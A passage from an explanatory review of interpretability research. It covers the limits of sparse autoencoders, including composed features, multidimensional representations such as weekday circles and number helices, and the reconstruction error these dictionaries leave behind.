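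One reader suggested testing whether the model uses a feature by changing it and watching the output. In the four-neuron example, the result depends on the type of change. When the input is 2, replacing the "positive number" latent's activation with the one for −2 leaves the answer at 4, which shows that the sign isn't important. Removing the latent instead changes the answer to 0, which makes the sign look important. According to the post, steering may also fail to distinguish a true feature of the model from a direction that is merely close to one.

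All three cases challenge the assumption that a sparse description of the activations also describes the computation. They are all compatible with the linear representation hypothesis.

### Red squares

The remaining case resembles Smith's example of coloured shapes. Suppose a model represents red, blue, square and circle with four perpendicular vectors of length one, and later layers read colour and shape separately. Every input has one colour and one shape. The activation for a red square is the sum of the red and square vectors, so its length is √2, or about 1.41.

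| Dictionary | Active latents (L0) | Total activation | Latents for 2 colours × 2 shapes | Latents for 3 × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate colours and shapes | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| One latent per combination | 1 | 1.41 | 4 | 9 |

Both dictionaries can reconstruct every activation perfectly, so only the sparsity penalty separates them. The penalty is lower for the combinations, whether it counts active latents or adds up their activations. Weakening it shrinks the difference but doesn't reverse it. With two colours and two shapes, both dictionaries need four latents. With ten of each, the combinations need 100 latents instead of 20, which leaves fewer for everything else the dictionary has to cover.

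Till (2024) made the same argument in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, published that February, three months before the Golden Gate demonstration. Till added that a dictionary can represent common combinations of features instead of rare features. Suppose a dictionary has room for only one more latent, which could represent either a rare feature or the combination of two common ones. If each feature has a strength of 1 and the penalty weight is 0.1, omitting the rare feature adds 1 to the reconstruction error and removes 0.1 from the penalty, so the loss rises by 0.9 each time the feature occurs. The combined latent lowers the loss by about 0.06 each time the pair occurs. Training therefore favours the combination if the pair is more than about 15 times as common as the rare feature.

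A month later, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. They built a small network of the kind Elhage and colleagues had studied and gave it two pairs of features, like two colours and two shapes. The network compressed these into two dimensions, with each pair at opposite ends of its own axis, so the combinations lay on the diagonals. The team then trained SAEs on the compressed activations, varying both the learning rate and the sparsity penalty a hundredfold. The SAEs mostly learned the combinations instead of the original features, and did so most cleanly when the two features in an input varied in strength independently. Even when 75% of inputs contained only one feature, the SAEs didn't reliably find the original features. Till had proposed penalizing latents that point in similar directions, but this didn't help,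 because the four diagonals are just as far apart as the four original directions.

Some readers objected that this was not a failure, because the activations don't show which axes the experimenters had in mind. The diagonals even have a lower average total activation, about 0.94 compared with 1 along the original axes, if the two strengths vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1. Both descriptions normally need two active latents. Anders conceded that in the simpler dataset, where both strengths were always equal, the real features were not the ones the team had claimed. The objection weakens the experiment as evidence that SAEs work badly, but it supports the Apollo argument, because if two descriptions fit the activations equally well, only the later computation can show which one the model uses.

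An SAE will sometimes learn the original features rather than combinations of them. Replying to a reader of their post, the Apollo researchers described a model with nine features of one kind and nine of another, with three of each active on an average input. A dictionary of all 81 combinations would have nine active latents, one for each active pair, while a dictionary of the 18 separate features would have only six, so a well-tuned SAE would learn the 18. The Apollo researchers added that this still would not prove the model uses those features, since the sparsest description need not be the one it uses. Anders and colleagues also expected larger sets of features to favour the original ones, and a reader pointed out that Sharkey and others had already had success in a similar experiment with many more features and dimensions.

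Part of the problem may come from poor settings. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) finds that SAEs mix correlated features when L0 is too low or too high, and separate them correctly at the right value. It also concludes that most SAEs in use have too low an L0, which researchers can correct without abandoning the method. But *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) and *Tree SAE* (2026) still list composition among the method's failures, along with related faults in which latents split into narrower ones or stop firing where a narrower one fires instead.

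### How much the Apollo cases prove

One reader commented that the post contained no conclusive argument, and its authors agreed, saying they had put "may be doomed" in the title for that reason. Another reader argued that a single layer is a very good place to start because its activation contains all the information the model needs for its prediction.

A more interesting reply is that the wrong level of description can still be useful. If an SAE finds "red square" and "red circle" where the model uses "red", a researcher can add up the effects of the two latents to recover the effect of redness. On this view, the job of interpretability is to translate the model's computation into human terms, and translations can differ without being false. One objection is that the same defence would justify studying raw neurons. They describe the activations without error, and a researcher can also recover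 every feature from them by addition. The reader accepted this but pointed out that people can understand "red square" and usually cannot understand a list of neuron values.

Both positions are right, for different purposes. Combined latents do little harm to someone who only wants to know whether a model represents colour. Someone who wants to trace how the model uses colour has to merge them correctly first, which requires looking at later layers. The paper takes that as conceding its point, because the whole purpose of a decomposition is to work out the model's features from its later computation.

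Some methods already use more than one layer, including transcoders, which learn to imitate what a layer computes, and crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for several layers. The paper considers these a step in the right direction but acknowledges that the basic versions still fail on the unused curve and on colour and shape. If a layer only rotates the plane, for instance, the curve is present before and after, and a transcoder can predict each rotated segment from the original one. Transcoders should do better with x², since the layer's output contains the square, though the paper expects basic versions to struggle before probably succeeding.

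Other methods account for how each direction affects the model's output, which would help expose the unused curve. The authors found one such technique brittle and painful to train, though their experience with it was limited. Apollo was also trying to split up the weights directly. One reader doubted that weights alone could settle questions of safety, because even a complete account of how a classifier separates A from B does not show whether it is safe unless one knows what A and B are.

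### One activation in several bases

Lucius Bushnaq, who has worked on splitting networks by their weights, argues that even a perfect method for finding features might not yield a dictionary. The framing assumes that each feature is a single number and that a direction exists for reading it. SAEs also require the activation to equal the sum of its features, each multiplied by its own direction. Bushnaq believes many people think this requirement follows from the other two assumptions, and he gives a counterexample.

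Suppose a model represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space whose axes are attributes such as size and furriness. Some of its circuits read directions such as "elephant" to look up facts about particular animals. Others read attribute directions such as "size", perhaps the same one the model uses for houses. The animals and the attributes are both features of the model, because its circuits use them.

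No dictionary can list both the animals and their attributes with the values the circuits read and still add up to the activation. In a two-dimensional version, a bear might be 0.8 units of size plus 0.6 units of furriness, which makes a vector of length one. A circuit that reads size gets 0.8, one that reads furriness gets 0.6, and one that reads "bear" gets 1. If a dictionary lists all three features with those values, their sum is twice the activation, because the bear is already the sum of its attributes. Halving the values corrects the total, but then none of them match what the circuits read. Listing only animals gives the correct total and makes the animal circuits look simple, but a circuit that reads size then appears to have 1,000 small connections. Listing only attributes makes the animal circuits look complicated instead.

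In Garg, Kleinberg and Peng's terms, linear accessibility holds here, but linear representation fails for the full set of features. Bushnaq guesses that this is common, because a language model contains many circuits and there is no obvious reason for them all to use the same features.

The main objection is that if attributes fully determine an elephant, the model has no separate concept of an elephant. Such a model could not distinguish a tiny, furry, pink elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes, so the attributes would be the real units and a good dictionary should list only those. Bushnaq replies that the same argument would apply to neurons, since every direction is a combination of neurons, and that a dictionary of attributes alone would still make the animal circuits unreadable. He also suggests a variant with 100 dimensions, 50 for attributes and 50 in which each animal has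 its own arbitrary position. He expects the same problem there but says he should double-check. The remaining objection is that, in practice, giving up a single dictionary helps only if another method can find each circuit's own features.

### What each SAE design can find

The arguments so far treat SAEs as a single method, but *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each SAE design suits concepts arranged in a particular way. A latent responds to one concept and nothing else only if the region of activation space where it is active matches the region the concept occupies. The formula that determines when latents are active limits the possible shapes of these active regions, and so limits which concepts the SAE can isolate.

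| Design | How latents switch on | What it assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | Each latent has its own threshold | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
| TopK | Only the k strongest latents stay on | Concepts differ in angle and all have the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE (their own) | Latents compete by distance to learned points | Concepts are separated by distance |

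They tested the flat-boundary assumption on clusters of points in a plane. A straight line could cut off the clusters far from the origin, but not those close to it. They measured how well a latent matched a cluster with the F1 score, which is 1 when the latent is active on every point in the cluster and on no others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a distant cluster but never more than 0.5 on a near one. SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on both.

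A further test used clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. TopK, which uses the same number of latents (k) for every input, explained 80% of a cluster's variation only when k was larger than the number of dimensions in that cluster. ReLU, JumpReLU and SpaDE used more latents for clusters with more dimensions and mostly reached 80%.

Hindupur and colleagues then turned to trained networks. In a small language model trained on an artificial grammar, SpaDE had latents that matched parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. On an image model's activations for ten classes of picture, SpaDE's best latents scored highest for every class, with perfect scores for French horns and petrol pumps.

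These tests favour SpaDE, because Hindupur and colleagues designed it to handle the two properties that the artificial clusters vary. They also tested only mutually exclusive concepts, a restriction they acknowledge, although superposition matters most when several features are active at once. The labels in the image test come from the dataset, so a latent that matches French horns perfectly could still represent a feature of the activations that the model doesn't use. Hindupur and colleagues do not claim that SpaDE is the best design in general, and they warn that it can produce latents that are too specialized.

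The result still removes one argument for using SAEs. Researchers had presented the ReLU design as following from the linear representation hypothesis, but a concept can correspond to a direction without a flat boundary separating it from everything else. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if the usual tool for applying it misses some features. SpaDE, the remedy that Hindupur and colleagues propose, is still a sparse dictionary, but it changes what an entry in the dictionary means. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) builds on their work by contrasting concepts as directions, which an SAE can extend to any length, with concepts as points, which it can only average.

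Choosing the right SAE design requires knowing how the model arranges its concepts, which is much of what researchers hoped to learn from SAEs. The Apollo post describes the same circularity. Researchers can avoid it only by using evidence that does not come from the SAE they are choosing. Hindupur and colleagues rely on earlier measurements of trained models, such as the finding that some models represent the days of the week as a circle.

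## Features that need more than one dimension

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) reported the circle of weekdays in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They accept that an activation is a sum of features, few of which are active at once, but question whether each feature is a single number along a single direction. The circle has become the standard example of something that a single SAE latent can't represent. Later work has found many similar shapes and also raised doubts about what the circle represents and whether models compute with it.

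### What counts as irreducible

Finding a plane in activation space doesn't prove that a model has a two-dimensional feature, because the plane may just contain two one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift of the axes, it splits in either of two ways. It is separable if its parts vary independently, as latitude and longitude might for place names. It is a mixture if its parts never occur together and at least one of them needs fewer dimensions than the whole. Dog breeds could form a mixture, with a separate direction for each breed. A feature that doesn't split in either way is irreducible.

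Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so the team measures how close they come. The separability index is the least information that one coordinate gives about the other across all rotations of the axes. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit within a narrow band around a straight line. An irreducible feature should have a low mixture index and a high separability index, which, despite the name, means that it is hard to separate.

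Ideal shapes show how the two measures behave. If the seven days of the week sit at the corners of a regular heptagon, knowing a day's horizontal position narrows its vertical position to at most two values, so the coordinates are far from independent. The heptagon's mixture index is 29%, because a narrow band can hold only two of the seven corners. Three mutually exclusive features at the corners of a triangle score 67%, and points spread evenly around a circle score about 22%.

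### Finding circles with a sparse autoencoder

Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features with SAEs, even though each latent has only one direction. If an SAE described a circle with just two latents, both would be active at most points. Learning many latents at different angles in the same plane reduces the sparsity penalty, so a circle should show up in the dictionary as a group of latents that point in similar directions.

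The team grouped latents by direction, reconstructed activations with one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes. They found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century in GPT-2, and for the days and months in the larger Mistral 7B. Among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents ranked by the two indices combined, days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Each group also had a direction that measured how strongly the feature was active, so the full shape is closer to a cone than a flat circle.

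They could not explain why they found so few other interpretable multidimensional features. Perhaps there are few, or most need more than two dimensions, or the grouping method misses them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* supports the last explanation. It compares ways of grouping latents for days, colours and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B. Grouping by similar direction failed to bring together latents for the same concept, but grouping by which latents fire together succeeded. Latents that cover distant parts of a curve need not point in similar directions. A search by direction can therefore find a circle, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists.

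### Arithmetic on a circle

A circle suits the days of the week because it makes adding days simple. Each day is a turn of 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees. If Monday is at 0 degrees, Friday is at about 205.7. Adding six days is a further turn of about 308.6 degrees, for a total of 514.3, which is the same position as 154.3, or Thursday. A model that numbered the days from 1 to 7 along a line would get 5 + 6 = 11 and then have to subtract 7 to reach Thursday.

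The calculation needs both coordinates because Tuesday and Sunday have the same horizontal position, 0.62 on a circle of radius one, and differ only in whether they lie above or below the centre. Ziming Liu and colleagues had already found such circles in 2022, in small networks trained on arithmetic that wraps around.

Engels and colleagues tested whether large models use their circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so having a circle does not guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

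The team then edited the activations of the two larger models at the word naming the day or month. They found the plane containing the circle, moved the activation within it to the position of a different day, and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts. If the plane holds the information needed for the answer, the answer should change as if the prompt had named the other day. In early layers, this edit had almost as much effect as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. It usually had more effect than replacing the five directions along which the activations varied most.

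They also tested the plane that the SAE had learned from general text. They measured the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, which is negative when an edit succeeds. At layer 8 of Mistral, a plane fitted to the weekday prompts gave −2.58, and the SAE's plane gave −2.01. The SAE's plane was more robust to a change of layer. When the team applied both planes two layers earlier without refitting, the SAE's plane still gave −2.32, while the fitted plane gave 0.03.

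These experiments show that the models read the day from the plane, and that in Mistral the angle determines which day. They don't show that the models then add by rotating. A model could read "Friday" from the circle, convert it to a 5 and add some other way.

### Numbers, line lengths and beliefs

Other represented quantities also need several dimensions. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent whole numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled each number as a point on a generalized helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The number 37 is half a turn around the period-2 circle, like every odd number, two-fifths of a turn around the period-5 circle, seven-tenths around the period-10 circle, and 37 hundredths around the period-100 circle.

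The helix consists of a line and four circles, which together use nine coordinates. In GPT-J, the team changed one number in an addition problem, then restored the original number's activation. At the best layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 8.34. Restoring only the helix's approximation of that activation raised the score by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for an approximation using the nine directions of greatest variation and 3.09 for one using a polynomial curve. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the helix doesn't succeed just because it is flexible enough to fit any data.

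The helix is still an incomplete description of how the models represent numbers. It did worse than the nine directions of greatest variation when the models had to divide a number by 5 and round down, multiply it by 1.5, or solve x − a = 0. Kantamneni and Tegmark also proposed that the models add by rotating the helix, but could not isolate the step that performs the rotation.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single direction can predict a quantity well even when the model represents it in several dimensions. To continue text with a fixed line width, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to track how many characters it has used since the last line break. A single direction predicts that count with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect). Yet the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variation takes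 six dimensions. Many reported findings of one-dimensional features rest on probes of this kind, which can succeed even when the activations lie on a curve.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise. On a straight line, noise could easily blur neighbouring counts, while 150 perpendicular directions would take too much space. The model also uses the curve. Removing the six dimensions harmed its predictions mainly where a line break came next, and inserting the average for a different count changed where it broke the line. Some attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, rotate the curve for the current count to align it with the curve for the line width, which helps the model detect how many characters remain.

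*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* follows a similar counting curve in a small model through training. It reports that ablating the counting subspace early in training had no effect, and that the curve emerged as the model began to predict line breaks accurately.

In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues used theory to predict a shape in a model's activations before they looked for it. They trained a small transformer on sequences generated by a process with hidden states. To predict well, the model must track the probability of each state, and these probabilities together are called its belief. With three states, two probabilities determine the third, so every possible belief is a point in a triangle. If the states start out equally likely, and a symbol appears that state A produces 80% of the time and the others 10% each, the belief moves from the centre of the triangle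 to 80% A, 10% B and 10% C. For some processes, the beliefs after all possible sequences form a fractal, and the team recovered that fractal from the activations with a linear map. Engels and colleagues call this a clear example of a necessarily multidimensional feature, though one confined to a toy setting.

### Codes that use magnitude

All these shapes lie in small subspaces, so a model can add them to its other features. In 2024, Róbert Csordás, Christopher Potts and colleagues described an exception. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a fixed-size memory, to repeat what they had read. The smallest networks stored each item at a different order of magnitude, like the layers of an onion.

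For example, a network could store the digits 3, 1 and 2 as the single number 3 + 0.1 + 0.02 = 3.12. It could then recover the 3 by rounding down, subtract it, multiply the remainder by ten and repeat to get the other digits. All three digits lie along the same direction, so no direction can single out the middle one.

This is a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis as a claim about every network, but it is much weaker evidence about large language models. The larger recurrent networks in the same experiments learned linear representations, which suggests that the smaller ones used the onion code because they were short of space.

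### A ring or seven spokes

By 2026 some researchers were treating curves as the basic units of representation. A team at the interpretability company Goodfire reported in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that Llama 3.1 8B arranges colours on a curved surface with hue running around it. The team also found that SAEs spread such shapes over more latents than the shapes have dimensions, which takes up more of the dictionary. To represent calendar years, for example, many SAEs used some latents that fired on every tenth year and others that tracked the decade.

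If representations are curved, steering in a straight line should take a model through unnatural states. On an ideal ring, the straight path from Monday to Thursday passes within a quarter of the radius of the centre, where no day stands out. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared straight paths with paths along fitted curves at layer 28 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. The model's predictions passed through the days in order along the curve, but jumped between days that are not neighbours along the straight line. The outputs also strayed less from those the model produces without steering, by 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line for weekdays, and by 5.21 and 13.49 for people's ages.

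The finding supports curved steering, but it doesn't settle what the points between two days mean. Researchers observe seven clusters of activations and draw the ring through them. In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested the parts of the ring between the clusters and concluded that the model has seven discrete states arranged in a circle.

They first measured sensitivity, because earlier work suggested that a model's normal activations lie in regions where small changes have little effect. At layer 2, moving along the ring changed the model's later activations and output slowly near each day and quickly in between. The regions of lowest sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from the seven days like the spokes of a wheel. At layer 28, the response was smooth, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found. Gupta and colleagues explain that with so few layers left, changes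 in the activation translate almost directly into changes in the output.

The effect is larger for movement along the ring than for movement in all directions combined. Along the ring, sensitivity was higher between days than at them, by a factor of 3.7 in Llama, 6.7 in Mistral 7B and 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. In all directions combined, the factors were 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01. The team also accepts that low sensitivity is not a proven sign of a normal activation. For both reasons, this test would be inconclusive on its own.

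The tests of meaning are more convincing. Olah suggested in 2024 that if a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence of a continuous feature. Engels and colleagues ran a similar test and found that "very early" and "very late" moved a day towards its neighbours. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shifts with clock times and measured them. If the centre of each day stood for noon and time ran evenly around the ring, midnight would be about 26 degrees from the centre. The largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", produced shifts of similar size.

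They also steered the model along the ring in sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". If the ring encodes time, moving halfway to the next day should shift the predicted time by about twelve hours. It shifted by less than 0.02 hours, about a minute. An equally large push in a direction off the ring shifted the prediction by one to two hours. The model represents the time of day almost entirely outside the weekday plane.

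Another possibility was that the gaps represent uncertainty, much as the inside of Shai's triangle does. Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences that varied in how confidently they favoured one day over another, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". As the two days became equally likely, the activation moved towards the centre, staying close to one day's spoke. For days two apart, its average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius.

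In ordinary web text, activations for a single day of the week were scattered so widely that many appeared to fall between days. To find out why, the team replaced the day in each of 32,799 excerpts with each of the other six, then subtracted the average of the seven versions from each one. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, leaving seven clear clusters. Most of the scatter had come from the surrounding text, which shifted the activations for all seven days together.

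The weekday circle is a weaker counterexample than it first seemed if the days are discrete states. An SAE could give each day its own latent, and the days would form a heptagon, much like the pentagon of Elhage and colleagues. Read literally, the strict definition of a mixture covers seven isolated points, because any two of them lie on a line and so form a one-dimensional part. The softer index also barely distinguishes the heptagon from a continuous circle. But if the seven features were unrelated, nothing would explain their calendar order. Gupta and colleagues cite work showing that correlations in the training data can produce such an order.

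Weekdays are also a favourable case for the discrete view, because the concept has only seven values. Gupta and colleagues left continuous concepts such as colour for future work. Character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku look less like separate states, even though they are whole numbers. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes that typically missed the count by about five characters, which suggests that the representations of neighbouring counts overlap.

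### Circles the model does not turn

Even when a model represents a concept as a circle, it may not use the circle for a calculation that seems suited to it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, much as it would in an ordinary sum, and later converts 14 into February, instead of rotating the circle of months to reach February directly.

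The team traced the addition to layer 18, at the last word of the prompt. When they copied the part of the activation that carried the answer from the prompt "6+8=" into prompts about months, the model tended to output "February". Copying in the other direction made it output 14 or, for unexplained reasons, 114. Sums that lead to the same month were the most telling. One month after August and thirteen months after August are both September, the same point on a circle of months. When the team copied activations from pairs like this into addition prompts, the model output different numbers, such as 9 and 21, so it had not yet reduced the sum to a month.

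About 0.2% of the neurons in layer 18, 28 in all, do most of that layer's addition. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other neurons cut it only to 86%. The model uses the same 28 neurons for months, weekdays and hours. The month circle is present at the word "August" throughout, but at the end of the prompt, where the addition takes place, the team could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

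This is compatible with the edits that Engels and colleagues made, because moving "August" to another position on its circle changes which number the model adds, however it does the addition. But it does undermine the inference from a model having and reading a circle to it calculating by rotation. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, so other models may still rotate their circles. They also did not work out how the model turns 14 into February.

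The model does compute with multidimensional features, but they represent numbers rather than months. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, like those of the number helix, and each group computes the position of the sum on its own circle. Directions fitted to these circles on ordinary sums could also steer the model's answers about days and months, though the edits had to be ten times the features' normal size.

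A reported shape could also have arisen by chance. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, examined an award-winning paper that had found categories forming regular solids and hierarchies forming right angles. Random concepts produced the same results, and even concepts with opposite meanings produced right angles. The earlier paper had rescaled a space with so many dimensions that almost any two directions are close to perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, for example, the typical overlap between two random unit vectors is about 1/64.

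Chance can't explain the calendar circles. Twelve points placed at random around a circle would fall in calendar order about once in 20 million tries, counting any starting point and either direction. But the criticism that a pattern could be due to chance applies to any reported geometry that lacks a control like Kantamneni and Tegmark's shuffled helix.

### Linear without being one-dimensional

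In July 2024, Olah replied to Engels and colleagues in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. He admitted that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* had combined the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Mathematical linearity requires that features combine by addition and that lengthening a feature's vector only makes the feature more intense. A circle can meet both requirements if the angle gives the day of the week and the distance from the centre gives the intensity.

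Olah considers mathematical linearity the more important claim. Most work in the field can adapt with little change if some features have several dimensions, but if features aren't mathematically linear, "it's back to the drawing board". Engels and colleagues accept the distinction and call their features linear in the sense that each lies in a small flat subspace.

The hypothesis changed after the counterexample, but the restated version can still be proved wrong. Onion codes violate it, because lengthening an item's vector changes the item's position in the sequence instead of its strength. Gupta and colleagues' uncertainty test could also have counted against it, but the activation moved inwards along one day's spoke, as a mathematically linear feature should.

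Not every feature is one-dimensional, and the number helix and the counting curve are now stronger evidence of this than the weekday circle. The additive picture, in which an activation is a sum of features that each occupy a small subspace, has survived these tests in language models. Probing and steering for one chosen property still work almost as well, because any single point on a curve has a direction. The goal of listing every feature is harder to justify because, as Anthropic notes in its update, a curve contains infinitely many directions, none of them privileged, so the choice of ten latents to cover it in a dictionary is partly arbitrary.

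SAEs found the circles, which weakens the charge that the framing kept researchers from seeing other structures. Gurnee and colleagues also used a sparse dictionary to find their counting curve. They had first tried without one and made little progress, because they were training probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They think the dictionary still made the mechanism look more complicated than it is, which they call a "complexity tax". Their geometric description reduced this added complexity, but it took a lot of researchers' time and would be hard to repeat for concepts less orderly than a count.

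Researchers had reasons to doubt the one-dimensional assumption before they built it into their tools. Liu's circles date from 2022. That year, Elhage and colleagues promised an appendix on multidimensional features, which Olah says they failed to publish, and in 2023 Bricken and colleagues speculated about curved features. Adopting one-dimensional latents anyway was risky, but it did not hide the problem for long. Engels and colleagues published their circles in May 2024, about eight months after the first large SAE results on language models. They searched GPT-2 dictionaries that another researcher, Joseph Bloom, had released publicly.

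## What sparse dictionaries leave unexplained

An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly. In 2024 Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn asked whether neural networks contain "dark matter", meaning features so rare that dictionaries may never capture them. Other researchers now use the term for everything that an SAE's reconstruction leaves out. The amount left out depends heavily on how they measure it.

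### Three measures of the same gap

The simplest measure of what a dictionary misses is the fraction of variance unexplained. It divides the average squared reconstruction error by the error from always guessing the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the average. The dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance unexplained.

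The score can be badly misleading. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trace the problem to extremely large values that many language models produce at a few positions in a text, mostly regardless of its content. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, these values put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE can reconstruct that direction almost perfectly and do much worse on everything else. In GPT-2, the direction holds 97% of the variance. Their SAEs left only 0.4% of the total unexplained, but nearly all of that came from the other 3%, so they missed roughly 14% of the variance there. In Qwen 2.5 7B, SAEs that explained 99.96% of the total missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

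Only some published scores have this problem. For Gemma Scope, the Llama Scope dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the error outside the dominant direction is only 2% to 5% higher than the total. For Gemma Scope 2, it is about twice the total.

Researchers can also replace the original activation with the SAE's output and measure how much worse the model predicts text. They often convert this damage to a percentage by comparing it with the damage from setting the whole activation to zero. Zeroing does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. Suppose the model's loss is normally 2, rises to 3 with the SAE's output, and rises to 12 with zeros. The SAE has recovered nine of the ten points, or 90%, even though the rise from 2 to 3 means that the probability the model typically gives the correct next token has fallen from about 14% to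 5%.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) proposed a more demanding comparison. They inserted the SAE's output into the model and estimated how much computation it would take to train a model from scratch that predicts text equally well. They trained an SAE with 16 million latents on one layer of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the network. Measured against zeroing that layer's activations, the SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss. But GPT-4 with the SAE's output inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation.

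The 10% figure compares amounts of training compute, so it doesn't mean the SAE captured 10% of GPT-4's knowledge. Loss falls so slowly as compute grows that a small gap in loss corresponds to a large gap in compute. If loss shrinks with the 0.05 power of compute, for instance, training with a tenth as much raises loss by only 12%. The figure also covers only one dictionary at one layer, and replacing several layers at once would probably raise the loss further.

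The 10% figure dates from June 2024, and the measure does not seem to have become standard. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, still reports loss recovered relative to zeroing. It is therefore hard to say how much newer dictionaries have improved by the stricter standard.

### Splitting the error in two

Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error fell predictably as they added latents, but their curve fitted the data much better if it levelled off above zero. They had not expected this floor, because a large enough sparse autoencoder could in principle reconstruct anything.

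Joshua Engels, who had led the work on weekday circles, then studied the error itself with two colleagues. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined 329 SAEs, all from Gemma Scope or Llama Scope. For each one, they looked for the matrix B that best predicts the error from the original activation:

x − x' ≈ Bx

They call Bx the linear error and the rest the nonlinear error. They fitted B on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others.

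The linear part of an SAE's error may come from features it has not learned, and the nonlinear part from features it has learned but reconstructs inaccurately. If an activation has two coordinates and the SAE has learned a direction only for the first, the error is always the second coordinate, which a matrix can copy from the activation. If the SAE instead has a latent for a feature, but the latent switches off whenever the feature's value is below 0.5, the error is 0.4 when the value is 0.4 and zero when the value is 0.6. No matrix can reproduce that jump.

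B explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. In the paper's abstract, this range is given as about half. A linear probe on the activation explained 70% to 95% of the variation in squared error from token to token, so the size of the error was easier to predict than its direction.

As dictionaries grew with the number of active latents held roughly fixed, the linear error shrank, while the nonlinear error stayed almost constant in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and fell somewhat in other layers. Allowing more latents to be active also reduced the nonlinear error. Larger SAEs mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly as smaller ones did. When Engels and colleagues extended these trends to much larger dictionaries, the predicted error levelled off at the constant nonlinear error plus some remaining linear error.

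Adding either the linear or the nonlinear part of the SAE's error back to its reconstruction, each on its own, improved the model's predictions. Each part helped about as much as its size would suggest, with perhaps slightly more improvement from the linear part, so the nonlinear error is not harmless noise.

It is less clear that linear and nonlinear error differ in kind. The team trained a new SAE on each type of error from a Gemma 2 9B dictionary, where the two were about equal in size. The SAE trained on linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on nonlinear error left 59%. The first SAE's latents also scored about five percentage points higher on an automated interpretability test. Both differences are in the direction the team expected, but they are small.

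The team attributes the error to features the dictionary lacks, a dense signal that no sparse sum can capture, and mistakes the SAE introduces. To test whether their method could distinguish these sources, they used an SAE's outputs as artificial activations, since they knew exactly which directions those contained. They removed some latents and added noise either to the activations, to imitate a dense signal, or to the reconstructions, to imitate mistakes. Their estimates correlated with the amounts of noise they had added, at 0.98 and 0.90. But the method failed on artificial activations built from random directions.

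On this account, the nonlinear error consists mostly of the SAE's own mistakes, so "nonlinear" doesn't mean that the model stores features nonlinearly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cautions that predicting the linear part of the error shows that it has structure, but not that the structure consists of interpretable features.

### Errors that looked worse than chance

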